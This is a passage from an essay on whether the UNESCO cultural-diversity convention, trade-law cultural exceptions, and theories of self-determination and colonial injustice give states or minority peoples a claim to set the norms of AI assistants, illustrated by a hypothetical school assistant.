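A country that opens a market under a trade agreement normally may not favour its own products over imports. Many governments insist that films, music and television are different, and keeping cultural goods and services outside ordinary free-trade rules is called the cultural exception. In 2005 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a treaty supporting this practice. A government that wanted to favour a domestic AI assistant, or to regulate what foreign assistants tell people, might try to rely on the cultural exception or the treaty.

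### How culture stayed out of free trade

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 (GATT) let countries reserve part of their cinemas' screen time for domestic films. The argument over quotas resumed with television in 1989, when the European Community told its members to ensure, "where practicable", that broadcasters gave most of their airtime to European works, not counting news, sport, games and advertising. The United States, whose studios sold a great deal of television to Europe, objected that this was protectionism.

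In December 1993, at the end of the Uruguay Round negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), the United States still wanted Europe to open its audiovisual market, and France still wanted an explicit exception for culture. The resulting General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has no cultural exception, but it lets each country choose which service sectors to open. The Europeans made no commitments on audiovisual services and so kept their quotas. This protects them only where a service counts as audiovisual, and AI services may not.

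Canada got an explicit exemption for its cultural industries in its 1988 free trade agreement with the United States, but the agreement also lets the United States retaliate with measures of equivalent commercial effect. The North American Free Trade Agreement and the agreement that replaced it in 2020 kept both provisions. The exemption doesn't apply at the WTO, where the United States won a case in 1997 against Canada's 80% tax on advertisements in "split-run" magazines. These were Canadian editions of foreign magazines with little new content except local advertising.

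A 2018 European directive extended quotas to on-demand services such as Netflix. At least 30% of a service's catalogue must consist of European works, and the service must give them prominence. Prominence rules concern discoverability, meaning how easily people come across a work that is already available. Quebec's government introduced a bill in May 2025 to make French-language works easier to find on streaming platforms.

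### What the Convention provides

France and Canada led the campaign for the treaty, which UNESCO's General Conference adopted on 20 October 2005 by 148 votes to 2, with four abstentions. The United States and Israel voted against it. The American delegation argued that the text was so vague that governments could use it to justify trade barriers, and that some would use it to control what their citizens could read and watch. The treaty came into force in 2007, and its parties include China but not the United States.

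The aims in Article 1 of UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) include recognising that cultural goods and services carry "identity, values and meaning" and are therefore more than merchandise. Article 1 also aims to reaffirm states' sovereign right to adopt the cultural policies they think appropriate on their own territory. The drafters used "reaffirm" because they were restating a power that states already claimed.

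Any application of the UNESCO convention to AI would depend on the definitions in Article 4. Cultural expressions are those that "result from the creativity of individuals, groups and societies" and have cultural content. Cultural content means symbolic meaning, an artistic dimension and cultural values that come from or express cultural identities. A good or service is cultural if it embodies or conveys such expressions, whatever its commercial value.

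Article 6 lists measures a state may take, including regulation, public funding, support for public institutions and artists, and steps to make the media more diverse. A state may also provide opportunities for domestic works "among all those available" in the country and set rules on the language used. The list is not exhaustive, and it easily covers quotas and subsidies. Under Article 8, a state can go further and take "all appropriate measures" if it decides that cultural expressions on its territory are at risk of extinction or under serious threat.

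Under Article 2, no one may invoke the Convention to infringe human rights, including freedom of expression and individuals' ability to choose cultural expressions. A government that ordered every AI assistant to praise its leaders could not cite the Convention in its defense. Under the same article, states that support their own culture should stay open to others.

Under the first paragraph of Article 20, the Convention is not subordinate to any other treaty, and its parties must take it into account when they interpret their other agreements. But under the second paragraph, nothing in the Convention changes their rights and obligations under those agreements. A state that has promised to open its film market must therefore still keep the promise, although it can argue for an interpretation that is more favorable to culture.

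If two parties disagree about the Convention, they must negotiate. Either can then ask for conciliation, which ends in a proposal that neither has to accept. A state can opt out of conciliation when it joins the Convention.

### What the Convention was worth at the WTO

The treaty's best-known test came soon after it took effect. China allowed only state-owned companies to import books, films and recordings, and the United States complained to the WTO in 2007 that this broke promises China had made on joining. IP-Watch's *WTO Panel Rules China Must Open to Foreign Content* (2009) reported that the panel found China had breached its terms of accession, the GATT and the GATS. China appealed the ruling.

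China's main defence was Article XX(a) of the GATT, which permits measures necessary to protect public morals. It argued that importers had to screen foreign works and that only state companies could do this properly. China did not plead the Convention as a separate defence. According to the WTO Appellate Body's report, *China – Measures Affecting Trading Rights* (2009), it cited the Convention to show that cultural goods help shape a society, and asked the judges to be "mindful" of this.

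The judges accepted that China could invoke public morals, but held that its restrictions were not necessary, because the government could screen the works itself and let private companies import them. The Convention did not change the result, and could hardly have done so, because the United States was not a party and Article 20 leaves WTO obligations unchanged. Its influence might be small even in a dispute between two parties to the Convention. In a 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops, a WTO panel held that it had to consider another treaty only if every WTO member had joined that treaty.

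The ruling still left China with the right to refuse a book or film because of its content, which the United States had not challenged. In 2012 the two governments settled the dispute over films by raising the number of foreign films China admitted each year on revenue-sharing terms from 20 to 34. The WTO objected to China's limits on who could import, not to China having a cultural policy. A state that wanted to control AI norms would similarly do better to regulate what assistants do than to reserve the market for companies it trusts.

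The part of the ruling that bears more directly on AI concerns China's promise to open "sound recording distribution services". China argued that this meant physical products such as compact discs, but the Appellate Body held that the words were general enough to include music sold over the internet. The International Court of Justice reasoned in the same way about Costa Rica's right to carry tourists on a river. That reasoning could help a people argue that "cultural development" covers AI. In trade law it can work against the same people, because a government that opened a service sector in the 1990s may have unknowingly opened it to AI assistants.

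### Is an assistant's advice a cultural expression?

When the school assistant tells the eldest daughter to put her career first, its answer conveys a cultural value. But under Article 4, a cultural expression must also result from the creativity of individuals, groups or societies. The answer arguably meets this requirement indirectly, because the model learned from text that whole societies wrote. However, advice about a university offer is very different from the songs, films and books that the drafters had in mind, and a careers leaflet with the same message would not normally count as a cultural expression either.

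The assistant has a better claim to be a cultural service, at least sometimes. The definition depends on a service's use or purpose at the time it is considered. An assistant conveys cultural expressions when it retells a folk tale or recommends a novel, but not when it corrects an essay or explains a contract. The Convention therefore fits some of what the assistant does, but not the family advice that the minority region objects to.

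The Convention's strongest supporters have their own reason to resist a wider reading. If a model's output counted as a cultural expression, states might have to protect and promote it alongside the human work it competes with. One of these supporters, the International Federation of Coalitions for Cultural Diversity (IFCCD), brings together about thirty national organisations of artists, producers and publishers. Its *Analytical Elements Related to a Survey on Legal Options* (2025) asks the parties to recognise the uniqueness of human creativity.

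Under trade law, whether the European Union may favour European assistants depends on what kind of service an assistant is. The Union has made no commitments on audiovisual services, so it may favour European ones, but it has made broad commitments to treat foreign suppliers of computer services as well as its own. No WTO ruling has settled which category applies, and an assistant that writes code, plays music and comforts lonely people doesn't fit neatly into categories that negotiators drew up in 1991.

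The classification matters less than one might expect in the school case. The GATS rules against favouring domestic suppliers do not apply when a government buys services for its own purposes, though a separate agreement on public procurement binds some countries. The ministry can also set a standard that every assistant must meet, wherever its developer is based. Countries need a cultural exception mainly to treat domestic and foreign products differently, and a rule about norms doesn't have to do that. Such a rule could still be challenged if its wording shut out foreign companies in practice.

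### A quota adds works, a norm shapes answers

The analogy with quotas is weaker still. Suppose a streaming service offers 1,000 films, 200 of them European. It can reach the 30% threshold by adding 143 European films and removing nothing, since 343 is just over 30% of 1,143. The quota costs the company money but gives viewers more films to choose from, and those who dislike European films can ignore them.

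If a rule requires an assistant to tell pupils that an eldest child should stay with her parents, it replaces one norm with another rather than adding to the answers available, because every pupil who asks gets that answer. Television quotas are an intermediate case, because a channel has only 24 hours in a day and each European programme takes the place of something else. But a viewer who dislikes the programme can change the channel, whereas the schools in the example use a single assistant.

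Two kinds of rule would stay closer to the cultural exception. The first would cover recommendations. An assistant that suggests films to watch is doing the same job as a streaming service's home page, so a discoverability rule could apply to it with little change. The second would require the assistant to present the local norm as one view among several. This resembles the power in Article 6 to provide opportunities for domestic works among all those available, and it respects the individual choice that Article 2 protects. Neither article would support a requirement to teach only the local norm.

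Article 6 also permits financial assistance and support for public institutions, so a state that funds text collections or a national AI model is doing what states have long done for cinema. Trade rules may still limit a subsidy that excludes foreign companies if the state has opened that sector to them.

### Whose right is it?

The Convention gives its central right to states. Kriebitz and colleagues list it among the instruments that address collective cultural rights, and its preamble mentions peoples who express and share their values. But the operative articles give peoples much less. Parties must "endeavour" to create an environment in which social groups can make and enjoy their own cultural expressions, with due attention to minorities and Indigenous peoples. They must also encourage civil society to take part. A minority cannot use the dispute procedure, which is open only to parties.

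The Convention would therefore help the ministry against a foreign developer but do almost nothing to help the region against the ministry. It could even make the region's position worse, because a government can describe a single national standard for assistants as the protection of its culture. At UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in September 2026, the head of the Saudi Data and AI Authority said that countries should fit AI policy to their own national priorities and cultural contexts, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). That principle leaves open who decides what the national culture is.

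Quebec shows that a nation within a state can have its own cultural policy, but Quebec's power to legislate comes from the Canadian constitution, not from the Convention. A region with no legislature would first have to win authority from its state.

### What UNESCO has done about AI

UNESCO's members unanimously adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. Its section on culture covers matters such as linguistic diversity, training for artists, and how easily people can find local content. The IFCCD complains that it promotes AI as much as it warns against it.

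In late 2024 one of the Convention's own bodies, a group of 18 experts, recommended strengthening it with an additional protocol, a further treaty that states can choose to join. CDCE (2025), a Canadian coalition that campaigns for the protocol, quotes the group as saying that it was needed especially because of the challenges posed by AI systems. In February 2025 the Convention's Intergovernmental Committee adopted the group's other recommendations but not the protocol (CDCE, *Review of the Coalition's participation in the 2025 Intergovernmental Committee*, 2025).

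The Conference of Parties, which governs the Convention, took up the idea in June 2025. It had seven legal options, ranging from a non-binding declaration to an amendment of the Convention. The parties ordered a study of whether a binding protocol was desirable and feasible, though the CDCE announced afterwards that they had committed themselves to advancing one. They also agreed to revise the Convention's guidelines on the digital environment to take account of generative AI. The existing guidelines date from 2017, and CDCE (2025) concedes that very few parties have used the system for monitoring them.

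AI was one of eight main themes at Mondiacult, UNESCO's world conference on cultural policy, in Barcelona in September 2025. CULTAI, an independent expert group on AI and culture, launched its report there. According to NEMO's *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture*, the report covers creative practice, cultural rights and the risks of AI, and makes recommendations. In their closing document, the ministers reaffirmed that culture is a global public good and that everyone has the right to take part in cultural life.

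In February 2026 the Committee went further than it had a year earlier. According to IFCCD (2026), it agreed to recommend that the Conference of Parties adopt a protocol, and gave itself more time to revise the guidelines. The IPA, which represents publishers, describes the same work more cautiously, as a preliminary study of options that include a protocol. The Conference of Parties next meets in 2027, and the CDCE had earlier estimated that adoption could follow in 2029. A protocol would bind only the states that ratified it.

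So far this work has mostly concerned the people who make culture. The principles that the IFCCD wants in the guidelines include fair pay, transparency about training data and measuring the effects of recommendation systems. The IFCCD cites a forecast that AI will put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. During the February session it also objected to draft wording that recognised a "right to use AI" as part of artistic freedom. A protocol could address all these serious concerns without changing the school assistant's advice on family duty. It would cover AI values only if the drafters extended the Convention's definitions to what assistants recommend and present as normal. To help the region, they would also have to give rights to groups within states.

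Research may widen the agenda. In November 2026 UNESCO joined CULTURAI, a project with eleven partners and almost €5 million in European Union funding that will study how AI is changing the cultural sector. In *Artificial intelligence and cultural cooperation*, Jambu (2026) asks who helps make the rules that will govern cultural expression, and links the question to older inequalities of money and access between countries.

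### Trade pressure

Anything UNESCO adopts will have to coexist with trade agreements, and few of these mention the Convention. UNESCO's *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026) counts 269 trade agreements since 2005, of which only 3%, or about eight, do so. That figure understates how well culture is protected, because states also use exemptions and reservations, or leave the cultural sector out of their commitments. But the 2021 trade agreement between Britain and Australia, both parties to the Convention, has a chapter on digital trade and no general cultural exception. UNESCO's report also finds that only one of 148 AI laws has culture as its main focus.

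The more immediate pressure comes from threats. In 2024 Canada's broadcasting regulator ordered large foreign streaming services to pay 5% of their Canadian revenue towards local content. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign rules on American technology companies, including requirements to fund local productions. That June, he broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and Canada withdrew the tax within days. The tax wasn't a cultural measure, but the episode showed how quickly a government can give way when most of its exports go to one country.

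A legal exception offers limited protection against such pressure. Canada's exemption allows the United States to retaliate, and the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments to it. A ministry could write a standard for school assistants that did not discriminate and complied with trade rules, and still drop it because the developer's government threatened a tariff on the country's steel.

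## Is the complaint about outside power rather than culture?

If a government drops its standard for AI school assistants because a foreign power threatens its steel exports, its complaint doesn't depend on culture. It would have the same complaint even if the assistants' advice suited its people perfectly. Several philosophers base self-determination on complaints of this kind. They ask who holds power over a people, whether or not that people shares a language, a religion or a way of life.

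Suppose the school assistant's developer surveys the minority region and retrains the model to give the same advice about family matters that most adults there would give. Someone who wants only to preserve the region's customs would then have little to object to. But the developer could still change the advice again next month without asking anyone.

### Living at another's discretion

Young (2005) argues in *Self-determination as non-domination* that self-determination should mean freedom from domination. The usual understanding is that a people governs itself if outsiders stay out of its affairs. Young objects that peoples who live or trade together inevitably affect one another, and that a strong people can control a weak one without entering its affairs, by setting the conditions under which it has to act. For example, the United States rarely interferes in Mexico's internal politics,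 but the American government and private American organisations can narrow Mexico's options.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as the power to interfere in some of another party's choices, at will and with impunity. One party dominates another to the extent that it has this power, even if it never uses it. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this definition to algorithms.

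The school assistant's developer has wide discretion. It can change the advice that every pupil in the region receives with a single update, whereas the publisher of an imported textbook cannot rewrite copies already on the shelf. The region has no contract with the developer and no vote in the developer's home country. It is harder to show that the developer could interfere in anyone's choices, because Pettit counts only more or less intentional attempts to make a person's options worse as interference. Honest advice with a foreign emphasis may not meet that test, but lying to pupils about university fees would. Pettit's definition requires only that the developer could make the assistant lie, not that it does.

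By that standard, television networks and newspapers may dominate their audiences too, which Hamilton accepts. By contrast, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that nobody can remove every possibility of interference, that nobody should try, and that people should worry about the risk of it instead. For most developers, the risk of deliberate lying to pupils is probably small. It is not negligible, because one change to a model's instructions can be enough to cause it. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed a single unauthorised change for the chatbot's unprompted remarks about "white genocide".

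Young recommends negotiation and shared institutions rather than isolation. A people that believes another's actions harm it has a right to negotiate about them, and peoples who constantly affect one another need joint institutions in which they have equal status. Peoples with few resources should get enough support to negotiate competently. Young takes Indigenous peoples as the model. Most of them live among other peoples and want self-government without a separate state, and Young observes that almost none think control over language and schools is enough without control over land and resources. Similarly, a people might care less about an AI assistant's family advice than about whether its schools could still function if the developer withdrew the assistant.

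In the school case, this would give the region a right to negotiate with the ministry and the developer, but not a veto. It would also protect the eldest daughter, because Young allows intervention when a self-governing group dominates its own members.

### Makers and takers

Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, asks why colonial rule had to end in order to find the value of self-determination. One answer is that colonial powers governed unjustly, but this leaves no objection to a colonial power that governs well. Another is that colonial subjects had no vote. Stilz tests this by imagining that France had overthrown Qaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya, and given Libyans the same rights and votes as French citizens. Most people would think the Libyans still had a claim to govern themselves separately.

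Stilz concludes that people are both "takers", who benefit from good institutions, and "makers", who want institutions they can regard as their own joint work. On this associative view, colonised peoples had a right to self-determination because they could not affirm the institutions others imposed on them. Willing political cooperation makes a group a people, so Belgians and Canadians can each count as one people even though each group speaks more than one language.

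Stilz's later chapter, *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, compares citizens to university colleagues who choose new staff together. Stilz would feel disrespected if the dean overruled the department, even if the dean appointed the candidate Stilz preferred. Parents in the region could make the same complaint about a developer that gave their children exactly the right advice, because they help to pay for and run the schools, but someone else has decided what the schools tell their pupils.

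The comparison works less well for assistants that adults choose for themselves. Albert Einstein reportedly regarded allegiance to a government as a business matter, like dealing with a life insurance company. Stilz thinks most citizens are more attached to their country than that, but most people probably do see their software that way. People can also come to accept what others once imposed on them. The United States annexed Hawaii after American plantation owners overthrew its queen, yet 93% of voters there later supported statehood.

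Stilz's associative view gives an outvoted minority a claim against its state only if the group has representative institutions and remains alienated over a long period, since losing some votes is a normal part of political life. If people in the region otherwise regard the state as their own, a dispute over one school assistant would not give them such a claim.

### Who authorised the developer?

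Lazar's argument covers private power as well as state power. He defines collective self-determination as reducing people's subjection to social structures that they don't control and that inadequately reflect their values. Those who govern others must use their power for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the authority to govern. He thinks this authority must come from the governed through democratic processes. Good results cannot replace it, so even a wise and kind dictator would lack it.

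Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when contact-tracing apps could work well on Apple's and Google's phones only by using a system the two companies had designed. To protect privacy, the companies chose a design that kept no central record of people's contacts, so the apps could not help health workers who traced contacts by hand. The companies may have struck the right balance between privacy and public health, but Lazar thinks the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries. He also argues that a company governs its users when its model refuses their requests under vague terms of service. In his view, the more important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from them.

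The ministry could reply that it has already provided this authority, because citizens elected the government, which bought the assistant. That is a good reply for anything the ministry knew about. But Lazar holds that authorisation, like consent, is doubtful when uninformed, and the ministry never asked what the assistant would tell an eldest child and knows even less about what a future update might change.

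A developer might instead claim that its expertise gives it authority. Lazar accepts that if trials show a treatment works, patients can reasonably choose it even if nobody can explain it, but no trial could show whether the girl ought to leave home.

Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about Claude's constitution. Abiri considers it the most sophisticated document of its kind, but objects that a team in San Francisco chose the values of a model used in dozens of countries. Publishing the document tells users what the company decided but doesn't make the company accountable to them. Abiri calls the problem a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has authority over the principles that govern AI. This leaves open which community should have that authority. Abiri praises an experiment in public drafting, but it consulted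 only Americans, who have no more authority over the minority region than the company does.

### Why a people, and not everyone affected?

The all-affected principle avoids the problem of identifying a people. It gives everyone whom a decision affects a right to take part in making it, for example by voting. Stilz rejects it, starting from the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Organisations can have similar rights. The 35,315 applicants Harvard rejected in 2016 have no claim to vote on its admissions. The Navajo Nation may decide whether its elementary schools teach in Navajo or English, although textbook sellers and English teachers have an interest in the result.

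A developer can use this argument too. If Harvard may choose its students, Anthropic may presumably choose Claude's character, as long as it wrongs nobody. But the right to design a product does not include deciding how other people's schools use it. The region's board could therefore refuse the assistant or write its instructions, but could not change the developer's norms for everyone else.

A vote among all users would give the region little control. Suppose 1 million of an assistant's 500 million users live there. They would have 0.2% of the votes. Some defenders of the all-affected principle would give more weight to people with more at stake, but even if each vote from the region counted ten times, the region would have only about 2%. Stilz argues that a tiny share of control over everybody is not self-rule, just as a diner gains no freedom when the whole table votes on what each person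 will eat.

A single vote within a nation also has almost no effect. Stilz answers that citizens can share a commitment to governing themselves together, which lets them accept decisions they voted against. An assistant's users have no such commitment. They are what Lazar calls an aggregate, a set of people with no rules for membership or for making decisions. They may also be the wrong set of people to have a say, since the assistant's advice will affect the girl's parents even if they have never used it.

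Some norms, however, affect too many outsiders for one people to decide alone. If an assistant helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims could live anywhere, so no people should be able to lift the ban on that help. Stilz agrees that self-determination gives no right to do others serious harm, but doubts that a vote among everyone affected is the best protection. If Peruvian factories polluted Bolivia, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians, but an international commission could hear the Bolivians' case and weigh their interests fairly.

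Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI" that belongs to both individuals and communities. It would entitle them to help set the aims, data practices and acceptable risks of the AI systems that shape their lives. The proposal rests on four grounds:

- Democratic decisions should include the people they affect.
- Justice requires AI to take account of minority values.
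- People should be able to form their own views of what is true and worthwhile.
- Society as a whole produces the data from which AI learns.

The first three grounds could support a say for a city or a patients' association as easily as for a people. The fourth could work against small peoples, because if producing data earned a group its say, English speakers would have by far the largest say. Mushkani and colleagues avoid this result by treating data as a common resource for communities to manage together, but that doesn't settle which communities should manage it.

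One of the nine projects they review shows that participation can work even when the participants are not a people. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations together designed an algorithm for distributing donations. In a test on past data, it gave higher priority to organisations serving poorer communities than human decision-makers had. The people with a stake in such a narrow system are fairly easy to identify. But a general assistant affects almost everyone in many different ways, and peoples often already have councils, courts and elections they could use to make decisions about it. This is a practical reason to give peoples the say, but it favours groups with such institutions over minorities whose states have denied them any.

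### Does a company dominate people who can leave?

Unlike the subjects of a state, who must obey it, customers can cancel a subscription. Pettit himself treats exchange in a competitive market as free of domination, because a buyer who dislikes one seller's terms can easily go to another. A developer that lost its school contracts whenever it ignored parents could not act with impunity.

Hamilton gives two replies, both about social media and online advertising. First, leaving can require too great a sacrifice, since a person who wanted to avoid Google's data collection would have to give up most of the internet. Second, people who leave still live under politicians and laws that other users' votes helped to choose. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* adds that consent counts only when people have a reasonable alternative. According to *Institutional Change on Digital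 Platforms*, users find it harder to leave as a platform grows, and their complaints have less influence once they cannot credibly threaten to go.

This evidence applies only partly to AI assistants. Someone who leaves a social network loses touch with people there, but an adult can usually change assistants without that loss. Switching is harder for a school system, which has contracts, trained staff and lesson plans built around one product. A supplier can use that dependence, as Google did with its search engine in American schools. Pupils cannot switch in class. The charge of domination is therefore strong where a public institution with few suppliers chooses for people who cannot switch, and weak where adults choose for themselves among several good products.

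Models that anyone can download, such as those from Meta and Alibaba, weaken the charge further. A developer cannot alter or withdraw a copy that already runs on a ministry's own computers. The ministry can also retrain it, as a Thai company and a Swedish institute did with Meta's small Llama 3.

But retraining made neither model better on its own country's questions, and it weakened the safeguards of both. Changing supplier may not change the advice much either, since Chinese and American models give similar answers on private morality. A country that relies on downloaded models also needs a foreign company to keep releasing new versions, unless it can build its own.

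*Sovereign AI* (2025) asks whether a model that a country builds itself is sovereign if its training data reflect other countries' values. Such a model is largely sovereign by Pettit's definition, because no outsider can change it at will. By Lazar's definition, its users may still be subject to a structure that reflects their values poorly, although their country now has more power to change that structure.

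The minority region may gain nothing from this. In India, according to *Sovereign AI*, the central government owns the AI infrastructure, while the states are often responsible for questions of language and cultural acceptability. If the ministry in the school case ran a downloaded model itself, the developer's power over the region's pupils would pass to the ministry.

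## Does colonial injustice give some peoples a stronger claim?

The argument from domination applies equally to every people that depends on a foreign developer, but a people's history seems to matter too. Suppose a European empire once ruled the minority region, its teachers beat children for speaking their own language, and the independent state continued the practice until 1970. A neighbouring region uses the same assistant but never suffered such treatment. If the first region has a stronger claim to a say over the assistant, the reason must be what others did to it.

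### Rights that depend on a wrong

A people has a primary right simply because it is a people, and a remedial right only because someone has violated another of its rights. Philosophers use this distinction mainly in debates about secession. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, Allen Buchanan holds that a group may break away without its state's consent only as a last resort against serious injustice. The injustices he lists are genocide and other large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and a state's persistent violation of agreements that let the group govern itself.

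Buchanan's theory is strict because secession often leads to war, and it takes territory from a state that may have a good claim to it. The theory also gives governments a reason to behave well, since a just state has no duty to let a region leave. These reasons hardly apply to AI norms, because an education board can rewrite an assistant's instructions without redrawing a border. Even in Buchanan's theory, a group that has suffered no injustice may have a good claim to self-government within a state. The philosopher Michel Seymour goes further in *Secession as a Remedial Right* (2007), arguing that nations have a primary right to internal self-determination, and that a state's failure to respect it is one of the injustices that can justify secession.

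The region therefore doesn't need to prove a colonial wrong to ask for a say. Proof may still help it show that a particular party owes it something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between a group that does no wrong by seceding and one that has a claim-right to secede, which obliges others not to interfere. Similarly, the region's board may be free to refuse the assistant without anyone having a duty to provide another. To show that the ministry must pay for a local version, or that the developer must retrain its model, the board needs a claim against that party, which a past wrong could provide.

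That wrong doesn't have to be colonial. If the ministry had promised the region control over its schools and then signed a national contract for the assistant, the broken promise would resemble the third injustice on Buchanan's list.

### From colonial rule to data

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) use "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They compare technology companies to metropoles, the centres of empires, and consumers and civil society to the periphery. One example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. Another is the labelling of training data by poorly paid workers, many of them in former colonies.

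Their discussion of who writes the rules for AI is more relevant to norms. They cite a 2019 review that found Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics. In the same year, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign an international declaration on data flows because they thought it neglected their interests.

These cases show inequality of power, but they don't all show that colonial history caused it. Mohamed and colleagues also describe how the company Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval. They connect this with the long history of experiments on African Americans, which is a history of racism within a country as much as of foreign rule. They also warn against dividing the world into "the West and the rest". China, for example, is hard to place on either side, because foreign powers forced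 it to open its ports and give up Hong Kong in the nineteenth century, but its companies now export AI models.

*Data colonialism* (Couldry and Mejias, 2018) and Couldry and Mejias's later work argue that companies now take the record of people's lives as a raw material, much as historical empires took land and labour. *Making data colonialism liveable* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019) accepts that the methods and scale have changed but argues that the drive to acquire resources has not, and it calls for new laws to regulate data colonialism. This argument gives people a complaint about how companies obtain data, but it doesn't single out formerly colonised peoples, because companies collect data in Stockholm as readily as in Accra.

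### Alignment as moral instruction

*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) applies the colonial comparison to AI alignment, which means training a model to behave according to chosen values. Colonial powers changed what their subjects believed about right and wrong. Varshney argues that this was partly deliberate, because rival moral traditions threatened the colonizers' claim to authority. In India, colonial rule led many Hindus to understand a varied tradition of moral argument as a single religion on the Western model.

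Varshney sees the same pattern in how companies align their models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers decides how far anyone else may retrain it, and its own moral training stays in place in the customised versions it allows. Companies also treat values such as harmlessness as universal without saying who must be safe from what. Firms that hire people to rate a model's answers can withhold pay from raters who don't apply the company's standards. Developers teach values through explicit instructions, although many societies teach them through stories, ritual and dance.

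The last criticism fits current practice less well than it did in 2024, since Claude's newer constitution mostly describes a character and relies on judgement, though the company still wrote it. The comparison with colonial teaching also has limits. A colonial school could punish a child for speaking her language, and the colonial government wanted that language to disappear. A developer doesn't need the region's customs to disappear in order to sell an assistant there. Pupils do have to use the assistant in class, but the ministry makes them. A critic of coloniality can reply that a pattern of power may continue after the original intention has gone. Even so, foreign influence without force or intent is a much less serious wrong than the one Varshney compares it to.

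Varshney's remedy begins with models that anyone can download. Communities would adapt them with a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which is much cheaper than retraining the whole model. A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weights. LoRA leaves a table $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, together they contain only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. A community trains just these two tables and can share them as an add-on.

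Communities would keep their add-ons in a public library, and a separate program would choose which to apply in each conversation. Varshney takes the idea of adapting to context from the Hindu concept of *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties particular to a person's situation rather than shared by everyone. For example, a doctor who believes in telling the truth may still lie to protect a patient from shock. The minority region could use its own stories about eldest daughters to train an add-on, without having to turn the stories into rules.

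This would give the region a useful tool, but not the authority it wants, which is to decide which add-on the school assistant applies to the girl with the university offer. Openness also helps people whose aims Varshney rejects. Hindu nationalists, whom Varshney condemns for using decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims, could contribute to an open library too.

### Who committed the wrong?

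The punishments in the region's schools were clearly wrong, but the developer had no part in them. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, decades after most formal empires ended. The former colonial power, by contrast, still exists and still honours old treaties and debts, so it can't easily disown its old wrongs.

Garner (2024), in *A troubled inheritance*, asks who owes what to whom once wrongdoers and victims have died, especially if nobody wants to hold children responsible for their parents' wrongs. Part of the answer is simple for the region, because its own state continued the punishments until 1970 and some of the pupils are still alive. The claim against that state is much stronger than any claim against a foreign developer.

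Profiting from the results of empire may add to a duty that someone has for other reasons, but it is a poor way to identify who has the duty. AI developers profit because models learn largely from English text, and English dominates the web partly because Britain had colonies around the world. One could argue that developers owe something for this, but Indian software firms and Kenyan call centres also profit from the spread of English, and few people think they owe reparations for it.

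Developers are more directly responsible for taking data. If a company copied recordings of a people's ceremonies without permission, the company itself would have committed a wrong, so the people's claim would not depend on inherited guilt. The natural remedy would be to delete the recordings or pay for them. The people would need a further argument to claim control over what the company's model tells their children about university.

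### Does the harm pass through AI?

Colonial suppression could affect a model through its training text. If schools punish children for using a language, fewer people grow up to write in it, so a developer finds less text and the model learns more from other societies' writing. This is plausible, but not true of every suppressed language. Japan pushed Korean out of schools in the last years of its colonial rule, yet GPT-4o did well on the Korean questions in the tests by Chae and colleagues. Amharic has relatively little text online, although Italy occupied Ethiopia for only five years and Amharic was long the language of government. Wealth and later policy also matter, so each people has to show how its own history led to the shortage of text in its language.

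The link to the assistant's norms is even weaker. A language with a million speakers would probably make up a tiny share of any model's training text even if nobody had suppressed it. Without the suppression, the assistant might write the region's language better but still advise the girl to put her career first.

Colonial rule also shaped some of the norms that people now defend as their own. In 1860 Britain gave India a penal code that criminalised sex between men, and versions of that law spread to other colonies. Some governments that inherited it now describe acceptance of homosexuality as a foreign value. Undoing colonial influence would require a model to discard the inherited norm, whereas under self-determination the present members of the society have to decide what they believe, whatever the origin of their beliefs.

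In *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, Lambrecht (2025) prefers the view that a wrong itself creates a claim to redress, whether or not anyone can show an injury. On a rival view, people can claim redress only if the wrong left them worse off than they would otherwise have been, which Lambrecht explains is difficult to show. Without colonisation, different couples would have met and most people alive today would never have been born, so it is hard to say that colonisation made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

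Lambrecht discusses only individuals' claims. A people may avoid the puzzle because it existed before the empire arrived and still exists. This reply works best on the corporate conception of group rights, which gives the group its own standing. On the collective conception, the group's claim depends on the standing of its living members, so the puzzle returns. Basing the claim on the wrong itself avoids the puzzle on either conception, but the claim is then against the old empire or the state that committed the wrong, not the developer.

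### Can an old injustice lose its force?

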